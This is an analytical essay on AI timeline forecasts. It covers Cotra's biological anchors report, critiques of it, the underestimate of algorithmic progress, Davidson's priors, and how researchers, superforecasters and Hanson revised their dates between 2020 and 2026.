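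Someone with a very long timeline could now point to the input they thought was wrong, such as the 10% weight on "none of these". Raising it to 25% while keeping the other weights in proportion lowers the chance by 2100 from 78% to 65%. The median passes 2100 once the weight exceeds about 42%. That is more than Cotra said one could defend, but it isn't absurd for someone who thinks training neural networks will never be enough.

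Cotra's forecast also depends on the price of computation continuing to fall. If it stopped falling in 2025, a developer spending 1% of US output in 2100 could buy only about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That would meet the median requirement for only two anchors, lifetime and short-horizon, which together have a quarter of the weight. Hanson expected hardware progress to slow, so he could have objected to the forecast on these grounds.

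A skeptic could also deny that computation is the main obstacle. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra released her work, argued that such a person could still use her framework. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck could greatly raise the computation requirement, then lower it at the rate they expect data collection to improve. The commenter's broader claim that everyone should derive their timelines from some version of the model goes too far, because Hanson doubted that any amount of computation would substitute for thousands of separate insights. He could set the requirement extremely high to express this doubt, but the resulting forecast would only reflect the pessimism he had put in.

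Cotra does not seem to have had Hanson's view in mind. In the 2021 interview she said that people's timelines had split artificially into two camps. One expected AGI any day now because computers as powerful as the brain were already cheap. The other thought that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, could not produce AGI, which was therefore "really far away, I don't know, 70 years." She wanted to give people reasons for the dates in between. The 70 years she gave as an example of extreme pessimism was shorter than Hanson's most optimistic figure.

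Cotra said that if she had found no plausible way for transformative AI to arrive within 30 years, Open Philanthropy would have cared more about work that takes a generation to show results, such as reaching high school students and teaching the public to reason better. It would have talked less about AI, since the researchers who mattered might be the children of people alive now. She was answering a question about a wait of 40 to 80 years, and the interview did not cover a wait of centuries.

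### Objections to the method

Yudkowsky criticized the approach in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that how much of a resource a brain uses is weak evidence about a machine that works differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could first supply 20 watts to a computer. He also thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner, which would make the old estimates irrelevant.

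Scott Alexander's 2022 essay on the dispute quotes one of Yudkowsky's challenges, which was to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power but only the techniques of 2006. Techniques ten years older than AlphaGo's should need only about that much computation if the requirement halves roughly every two and a half to three years. In 2006, however, researchers were only beginning to publish ways of training networks with many layers. Yudkowsky's point was that a new method can make possible what the old one could not do with any realistic amount of computation.

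Alexander considered the reply that new methods are only more efficient ways of doing what is already possible, and that Cotra had already counted these gains under algorithmic progress. For example, a program with enough computing power could play perfect Go by searching every possible game. He compared this reply to a Victorian saying that one could reach space by standing a ship on end and climbing it, and that a spacecraft is just a more efficient ship. One can describe any invention as an efficiency gain, but that does not make its date predictable from past gains.

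Karnofsky answered Yudkowsky the same month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He called Cotra's report the largest influence on his timelines apart from his trust in other people's judgment. He thought Yudkowsky was mostly criticizing assumptions that Cotra had explicitly not made, including that developers would build transformative AI in the way she described. This is a good defense if her date is an upper bound, since a better method could only make AI arrive sooner. It is weaker if readers take 2050 as the most likely date, which is easy to do because it is her median estimate.

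Neither Yudkowsky's argument nor Karnofsky's supports a forecast of centuries. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's date was too late, and Karnofsky treated it as a reason to think AI would probably not arrive much later. The blogger nostalgebraist gave more support to later dates by arguing that the whole model rested on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, someone will eventually have enough for any finite task, even a simulation of evolution, so the anchors affect only the date.

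Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He thought AGI was on track to arrive before Moore's law broke down, so the objection had mattered little in practice. He also argued that every forecast assumes certain background conditions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth first. But Cotra expected hardware progress to slow eventually, and a slowdown is much more likely than a meteor. The assumption of continued hardware progress matters little if AI arrives in the 2030s, but it matters a great deal for a forecast of what happens by 2100, as the calculation with frozen prices shows.

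*Projecting compute trends*, Epoch AI's forecast of training runs, has the same weakness. It projects that the largest run will pass the median of all six anchors by 2080 even if algorithms never improve, with a central estimate of 10⁴³ FLOP for that year. At Cotra's lowest price, that run would cost about $20 million trillion, roughly 200,000 times the world's current yearly output. The projection therefore depends on hardware improving far beyond the limit she thought plausible, and it does not independently support her conclusion about this century.

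Other reviewers questioned how Cotra had combined her estimates. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, written in April 2020 about an earlier draft, the economist David Roodman objected mainly to her use of many anchors at once. According to Alexander's 2026 review, using many anchors made little difference, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel, and a model with only a brain-sized network and training examples lasting hours to days gives almost the same dates.

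*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) made a more serious criticism, that Cotra had used a wide distribution for the computation needed in 2020 but single figures for other inputs, such as how fast prices would fall. If she had allowed for uncertainty in these too, her final distribution would have been much wider, with more probability on early dates and on dates after 2100. This is the best technical reason to think that 22% was too low when she wrote, though the added uncertainty would not by itself move the median past a century.

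### The error in algorithmic progress

In a 2026 review, Alexander tested the model against what had happened. He thought its date now looked about twenty years too late, although Cotra had been right that progress would come mainly from more computation and would be fairly smooth. He used John Crox's 2025 comparison of Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 with the growth rates forecast in Cotra's report and in a 2023 update by Tom Davidson. Davidson's update added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

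The most useful single measure is effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. According to Alexander, the two forecasters had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200%, tripling their efficiency annually. The forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close.

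A small difference in yearly growth becomes large over a long distance. Alexander described the distance to AGI as about 12 orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹². That is roughly the gap between the 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. At a constant growth factor g, the time to close it is:

years = 12 / log₁₀(g)

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to close the gap | Date, starting in 2020 |
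|---|---|---|---|
| Only algorithms improve, by 30% a year | 1.3-fold | 105 | 2125 |
| Growth as forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Growth as forecast, but with algorithms improving by 200% a year | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Actual growth | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting only the forecast of algorithmic progress removes about 8.5 of the ten years between the dates given by the forecast and actual growth rates, which supports Alexander's diagnosis. The forecast rate gives 2042 in this calculation, rather than Cotra's 2052, because growth in her model was not constant. She assumed spending would rise rapidly until 2025. After that, her figures for prices, spending and algorithms multiply to only about 2.5-fold growth a year, and growth slows further as each approaches its limit.

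The row for algorithms alone comes closest to Hanson's position. If hardware and budgets had stopped growing after 2020 and algorithms had improved at the rate Cotra assumed, the gap would have taken more than a century to close. In her own model it would never have closed, because she capped the gains from algorithms at 100,000-fold. A gap of this size would take very long to close only if effective compute grew by less than about 32% a year on average, and it had been growing much faster than that for years before 2020. A defender of long timelines therefore had to argue that growth would soon stop or that the gap was far larger.

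Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. The study of image recognition she drew on would have given too low a figure even if she had used it unchanged, because a halving every 16 months means a gain of only 68% a year. On a logarithmic scale, her decision to assume slower progress than the study found accounts for about a third of the error, and the study accounts for the rest. Alexander explained that later research found much faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and most of the possible savings had already happened.

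He was less convincing about the anchors. He thought the short-horizon anchor was already ruled out, because by early 2026 models could do tasks that take people hours and were still not AGI. But that measures the length of task a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a model needs in training. A model trained on short examples might learn to do long tasks, and Cotra named this as one way the short-horizon anchor could be right. The anchor also has a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, thousands of times more than the largest training runs so far. Better algorithms reduce the requirement, but a model trained with less computation than required can't refute the anchor by falling short of AGI.

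Alexander thought Yudkowsky had been partly right. No new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared by February 2026, and the relation between computation and ability had stayed fairly regular. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s if either the existing approach succeeded early or someone found a better one, and Alexander thought the first was happening. He concluded that the blogger nostalgebraist had singled out the wrong input but had been right that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist had also mentioned algorithmic progress in passing as another number to distrust.

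### The same models with other people's inputs

In 2022 a forecasting tournament on existential risks asked participants, including superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests), about several quantities in Cotra's model. The Forecasting Research Institute put their answers into the model and reported the results in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (2023). With the superforecasters' figures for prices, spending and algorithms, and Cotra's figures for the computation required, the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters' direct estimate was 3.75%.

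The superforecasters accepted parts of the argument but not its conclusion. They may have thought that Cotra's anchors were far too low, or that even very capable AI would not make the economy grow ten times as fast. They may also have failed to connect their answers, as researchers did in surveys that asked about jobs and tasks. The tournament did not ask how much computation would be required, so we cannot tell from the results which explanation is right.

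The inputs they did give were too low on spending. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI estimated that the most expensive run of 2023 had already cost $60 million. They also expected spending to grow by only 6 to 11% a year, while Cotra had assumed 41%.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a later model, estimates how much training computation a language model would need before its writing became indistinguishable from a person's over long passages. It bases this on the measured relation between a model's training computation and its errors, so it does not need the brain as an anchor. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that Epoch's own inputs gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI. Inputs from superforecasters in the XPT, a forecasting tournament, gave 2065, and those from the tournament's subject experts gave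 2052. Despite the gap between these medians, all three sets of inputs gave a sizable probability that transformative AI would arrive after 2100 or never: 20% with Epoch's, 26% with the experts' and 34% with the superforecasters'.

### Davidson's forecast without biology

Davidson took a very different approach in his earlier *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (March 2021), also written for Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation when AI research began in 1956. Each year this person learned only how much effort and computing power had gone into the field, and that nobody had yet built AGI. Davidson asked what they should believe. By AGI he meant programs that could do virtually any mental task as well as a person and at no greater cost. The isolated forecaster would know nothing about what AI could do or how its computation compared with a brain's.

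In the simplest version, each year is one attempt. Davidson looked at how often other ambitious research goals had succeeded and settled on a chance of about 1 in 300 for the first year. Each failure then lowers the estimate slightly. This is a version of Laplace's rule of succession in which the forecaster starts out more doubtful. After 64 years of failure, the chance of success within t more years is:

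P(T ≤ t) = t / (363 + t)

From 2020, this gives a probability of AGI of about 4% by 2036 and 18% by 2100. The median wait is 363 years, which puts AGI in 2383. That wait is close to the 372 years AI Impacts had derived from Hanson's informal survey, although the two calculations share only a reliance on the past.

Davidson's overall estimates were somewhat higher. In other versions he counted attempts by the number of researchers or the amount of computation instead of by years. Both were growing quickly, so these versions included many more attempts in the near future. His central estimates were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. He considered 1% to 18% reasonable for 2036, and 5% to 35% for 2100.

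| Model | Whose inputs | Median | Chance of arrival after 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Cotra | 2052 | 22% |
| Direct Approach | Epoch AI | 2036 | 20% |
| Direct Approach | Tournament experts | 2052 | 26% |
| Direct Approach | Superforecasters | 2065 | 34% |
| Semi-informative priors | Davidson | After 2100 | 80% |

Cotra and Davidson worked for the same funder and published within seven months of each other, yet Davidson left more than three times as much probability for after 2100. They forecast slightly different events, but that cannot explain such a large gap. Cotra assumed that enough computation, used in roughly the known way, would probably produce transformative AI, so she could estimate how far away that amount was. Davidson deliberately excluded any estimate of the remaining distance, so in his framework 64 years without AGI could only count as evidence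 that the problem was hard. He offered the result as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence, not as a complete forecast.

Someone who distrusted comparisons between computers and brains, and saw no other evidence of how near AI was, could therefore have used Davidson's method to defend a very long timeline. Unlike Hanson's extrapolation, the method does not rely on a few experts' impressions of progress, but its result depends heavily on the probability assigned to the first year. The outside view in the 2020 LessWrong thread used the same formula with 64 in place of 363, which gives a far shorter wait.

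## How estimates moved from 2020 to 2026

Davidson's isolated forecaster, who knows only that nobody has built AGI yet, would expect a slightly longer wait now than in 2020. In Davidson's simplest formula, six more years without success raise the median wait from 363 years to 369. Nearly everyone who followed AI came to expect a shorter wait, though they changed their estimates at different times and from very different starting points. The best evidence of this change comes from people who answered the same question more than once.

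### AI researchers after ChatGPT

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in 2022 and again in the fall of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The one-year change from 2016 to 2022 means little, since small corrections to the code and data later moved the 2022 figure by as much. The 13-year change came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The 2023 survey covered 2,778 researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but the added venues seem to have made little difference.

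Estimates still varied with the form of the question. In 2023, people who named a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Both figures were shorter than the combined estimate from 2022, so the change does not depend on the wording.

By contrast, the 50% date for full automation of labor moved later, from 2138 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, before moving earlier to 2116 in 2023. In 2022, two years after GPT-3, researchers expected to wait 142 years for machines that could do every job, up from 122 years in 2016. The expected wait first fell below a century in 2023, when it was 93 years.

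The jobs that respondents considered may explain part of that long wait. Before estimating a date for full automation, they again named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and the most common category was computer and mathematical work. By July 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) was saying in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that AI was probably best at well-specified software and machine-learning tasks. Many respondents had therefore expected late automation for a kind of work that AI was about to learn unusually fast.

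Researchers changed their minds much less about particular tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, their dates for 32 tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 became later. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had little room to move, but the change was also proportionally small. Taking one year off an eight-year wait, for example, shortens it by an eighth, while the expected wait for HLMI shrank by more than a third. ChatGPT seems to have raised researchers' expectations of AI as a whole more than their expectations of what AI would do in the near term.

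The estimates were especially wrong about mathematics. More than 1,000 researchers answered another AI Impacts survey in December 2024, and their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

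### Superforecasters from 2022 to 2026

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament on existential risks are the clearest case of a group with very long timelines after 2020. The tournament counted AI as transformative if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the superforecasters gave a 3% chance of such growth by 2100. Their median would be within a hundred years only if they put another 47% on the following 22 years, so they almost certainly had a very long timeline for transformative AI, although they gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070.

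Their answers conflict. They gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, which is higher than the chance they gave of the same growth by 2100. About 26% of them thought AGI was at least as likely as not by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. They also gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, and about a 75% chance that he would by 2100.

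In April and May 2026, the organizers of that tournament asked a similar question of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median member of each group gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

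The experts gave a median of 2050 and quartiles of 2039 and 2065, all assuming that agreement comes this century. To include the 20% chance that it doesn't, we multiply each probability by 0.8. This gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the ordinary median is in the late 2050s.

The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 and an 80% chance by 2100, compared with 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100 in the question about Bostrom. A panel majority and a single philosopher may have different standards, and the 2026 definition leaves out most physical work. Even so, the comparison suggests that superforecasters roughly doubled their estimate for the middle of the century but raised their estimate for 2100 only slightly. They still gave about a 20% chance that AGI would come after 2100 or never, close to the chance Cotra gave in 2020 that transformative AI would.

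The superforecasters' recent record suggests that their forecasts may still be too slow. Todd compared forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on total output and employment, which are the effects most directly relevant to the superforecasters' doubts about explosive growth.

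### Cotra, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum

Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Among other changes, she raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar would buy in 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. A newer chip was two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid a half to a third of the prices she had assumed, and developers were using a larger share of each chip's capacity. In her model, the ratio of the computation a developer can afford to the computation required grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, so getting 9.5 times as much for a dollar brings the date forward by only about two and a half years. She had also become less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, so most of the ten-year change must have come from other judgments.

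LessWrong readers moved much further. Their median date for the Singularity was 2080 in 2016 and 2040 in a 2023 survey. In the 2023 survey, their median date for AI that can do experts' intellectual work was 2030. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* compares these figures with polls on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, where the median was 2035 for the same level of AI and about 2038 for the Singularity. Voters were not limited to early dates, since they could choose dates as late as 2300, "later" or "never". The organizer suspected that people who worked on AI were more likely to vote and had shorter timelines than other effective altruists.

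People may now expect a shorter delay between human-level and superhuman AI, which could explain part of the shift in Singularity forecasts. In 2013, the most cited AI researchers gave an even chance that this delay would be 30 years or less. In June 2026, Scott Alexander wrote in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, that there was an even chance it would take less than four years to go from AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs to AI that is smarter than the greatest geniuses in 90% of fields.

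| Forecaster | Event | Earlier 50% dates | Latest 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | HLMI | 2061 (in 2016), 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) |
| AI researchers | Full automation of labor | 2138 (in 2016), 2164 (in 2022) | 2116 (in 2023) |
| LessWrong readers | Singularity | 2080 (in 2016) | 2040 (in 2023) |
| Cotra | Transformative AI | 2050 (in 2020) | 2040 (in 2022) |
| Ord | AGI, then transformative AI | 2034 (in 2017) | 2038 (in 2026) |

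Ord's date moved slightly later, but his view may not have changed at all, because the newer date is for transformative AI, a more demanding event than AGI. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), where he gave that date, defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. People who already expected AI in the 2030s had little reason to change their estimates, and most of the change since 2020 came from people who had expected it later. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average predicted wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a period of five years.

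### How much of the change Cotra's report caused

The best evidence that the report changed minds comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI-safety researcher who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. He said that adjusting the report's inputs had shifted his view to about 2030. According to Cotra's figures, a developer in 2030 could afford to train a model that would have needed about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. If Kokotajlo changed only the estimate of the computation required, he had to put it near that figure, about 100,000 times lower than Cotra's middle anchors. The early date therefore came from his own belief about computation, which he converted into a date using the report's method.

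The report also became a common starting point for argument. Yudkowsky attacked its anchors, Davidson extended its model, and the tournament's organizers ran it with other people's inputs. This made it easier to see where people disagreed, but it did not push everyone toward earlier dates. Six of the eight medians at FHI in 2017 were earlier than 2050, so anyone there who adopted Cotra's median would probably have moved to a later date. In an online exchange before her 2022 revision, someone cited the report's median, then about 35 years away, to argue that Kokotajlo should not treat a wait of under 20 years as the normal view.

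There is little sign that the report affected estimates outside AI-safety circles. The researchers' 2022 date for HLMI was within a year of their date from before the report, and their date for full automation had moved later. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gave a median of about 2090, and their direct estimates were later still. If the report had caused the general change, dates should have moved in 2021 and 2022, but the researchers' dates moved in 2023, after ChatGPT.

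Even among specialists, the effect of Cotra's report is hard to separate from other causes. OpenAI released GPT-3 three months before the report, so someone whose timeline shortened that autumn could have been reacting to either. Paul Christiano's forecasts provide a partial check. In a March 2026 statement quoted by Wiblin, Christiano placed the current situation at around the 90th percentile of his timelines from both 2019 and 2021, apparently meaning that progress had been faster than in about 90% of the futures he had considered. If the percentile was the same for both years, his expectations changed little between them, even though GPT-3 and the report both came out in that period.

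The report therefore probably shortened some AI-safety readers' timelines and perhaps lengthened others'. It can explain only a small part of the change in estimates since 2020. Cotra changed her own estimate by ten years in less than two years while keeping the same framework, which suggests that new information mattered more than the method.

### The changing meaning of "long"

In the same exchange, Kokotajlo said that the reasonable people he knew of had medians between 2 and 40 years away. He called people who said 50 years or more "relatively rare among timelines experts" and "pretty silly". He was describing people whose judgment he respected, so the range partly reflected his own view. The other participant objected that he had presented no evidence of a consensus and that machine-learning researchers gave later dates in surveys. They agreed to use numbers instead of "short" and "long".

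Most people kept using the terms "short timelines" and "long timelines", but their meanings changed. In 2025 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalled that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought very advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no evidence that it would come within about 30. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord's example of a long timeline was the forecast of Epoch AI co-founder Ege Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Wiblin likewise said that skeptics in the AI industry expected superintelligence in 15 to 25 years.

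In 2016, a forecast of human-level AI in 2045 meant a wait of 29 years, just within the 30 years that the older skeptics ruled out. By 2026, the same forecast counted as a long timeline. Hanson's forecast of a century had moved from the far end of the debate to well outside it, so "long timelines" in a recent article may not mean anything like his view.

These labels describe opinion within a fairly small group. A commenter on Toner's essay recalled that someone had recently asked a room full of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes". The commenter acknowledged that the physicists may have known less about recent AI, but AI specialists may also underestimate the difficulty of physics. By contrast, half of the self-selected forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* expected HLMI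 by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040.

### Hanson's later forecasts

Hanson gave his median of roughly 2150 in an undated magazine contribution. He probably wrote it in 2021 or 2022, because he mentioned DALL-E, which OpenAI introduced in January 2021, and treated GPT-3 as the current language model. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive in the next thirty years, and offered to bet on it. He also explained why demonstrations no longer persuaded him. In 1983, as a physics student, he had read about impressive AI programs, concluded that machines were close to human ability, and left for Silicon Valley to work on AI. He later decided that he had badly underestimated how far machines still had to go, and that people make the same mistake every decade.

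Hanson still thought AGI could take a hundred years when he debated the podcast host Liron Shapira in July 2024, according to *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*. The measure he considered most relevant was the share of jobs that machines could do more cheaply than people. When Shapira asked whether people might still do some jobs better than AI in 2100, Hanson answered that this was "not at all crazy". Shapira preferred to track how many kinds of problems AI could handle and how well. He pointed to self-driving cars, which had replaced few drivers but could already drive around San Francisco. Hanson wanted a theory of why he should track another measure before he would worry about it.

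His measure has the advantage that a demonstration can't inflate it. But a low share is weak evidence of a long wait unless it is also growing slowly. Combined yearly revenue of $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic is about 0.1% of world output. Suppose that AI's share has to reach 50%, which is 500 times as much:

| Growth in AI's share per year | Years to go from 0.1% to 50% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 127 |
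| 20% | 34 |
| 100% | 9 |

Hanson wrote that AI's share of the world economy was very low and rising very slowly. The share is still very low, but it is no longer rising slowly. According to Wiblin, the two companies' combined revenue grew at a yearly rate of about 700% in the first half of 2026. Revenue cannot grow that fast for long, because the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year, and AI companies are on course to use a huge fraction of the world's chips by 2030. A defender of Hanson could expect AI revenue to level off at a few percent of world output, but would need to explain why it would stop there.

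Revenue also depends on how fast firms adopt AI, so Hanson's measure can stay low after machines become able to do the work. Someone who uses it to forecast human-level AI, as most people define it, will tend to predict a date that is too late.

Hanson has become less confident about emulations. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, a 2026 podcast interview, he feared that the world he had described in *The Age of Em* would come later than he had hoped, but he still saw a substantial chance that emulations would be the first human-level machines.

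### Others who still allow for a century

Few people now give a median of a century or more. Scott Aaronson, one of the best-known people who once did, found "a few thousand years" more reasonable than a few decades in 2009, but wrote in September 2026 that the Singularity seemed to have already started. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes Aaronson's explanation that he no longer expected anyone to ever need him to prove a theorem. Aaronson thought that twenty years earlier, the recent news would clearly have looked to him like the beginning of a Singularity.

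Other skeptics decline to give a date. One person who commented on *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* put the chance of AGI by 2035 far below 1 in 10,000, because prominent researchers had completely different ideas about how to build it and nobody had a correct theory of intelligence. Asked for a median, the commenter used a random number generator to pick a wait between 1 and 275 years, got 133 and then 58, and saw no way to do better. Picking evenly from that range gives a median of 138 years and a 64% chance of a wait over 100 years. But the range came from the poll, whose last numbered option was 2300. If that option had been 2100, the median would have been about 38 years, so the commenter's method supports uncertainty rather than a very long timeline.

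In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that AI may never be able to sustain itself without people, while Cotra, who now works at the AI-evaluation group METR, thinks that ability is nearly imminent. This would be much harder than matching humans at desk work, because the machines would have to maintain themselves and keep increasing their numbers after every human had died.

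In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, even though future jobs will be radically different. This skeptical argument does not depend on a distant date for human-level AI, so Hanson's expectation that people will still have jobs in 2100 could come true even if Hanson's own date is wrong by a century.

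Very long waits now appear mainly as low-probability outcomes in people's forecasts. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves about a 10% chance of a longer wait. Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but he gives at least a 10% chance that it will arrive after 2050.

### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Estimates moved toward earlier dates unevenly. Timelines shortened in early 2025 after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that they lengthened in the second half of the year, to longer than they had been before those models. They then shortened again as AI agents began to finish substantial programming projects. By July 2026 the year's evidence had moved Wiblin's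 own date about a year earlier. He still thought progress might take until the mid-2030s, because AI remained much worse at messy work, such as running a shop, than at tasks with clear instructions and automatic feedback.

METR tracks this progress by estimating the length of tasks that AI can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Wiblin reports that this length doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months after that. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR no longer had tasks long enough to measure them well. If the length kept doubling every four months from 24 hours, it would reach a working year, or 2,000 hours, in about 26 months. But the measure covers mainly software tasks, and a 50% success rate is too low to replace an employee. By METR's rule of thumb, when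 AI succeeds at half of its attempts at tasks of a given length, it always completes about a third of those tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest.

In his March 2026 statement, Christiano also wrote that "there could be a relatively fast takeoff starting very soon", meaning a rapid rise in what AI can do. He no longer saw strong quantitative signs against transformative AI coming soon, and thought a wait of one to four years was consistent with existing trends. This does not give his median, because he may consider a different wait more likely. But even 2030, the end of that range, is more than twenty years before Hanson's thirty-year bet would end.
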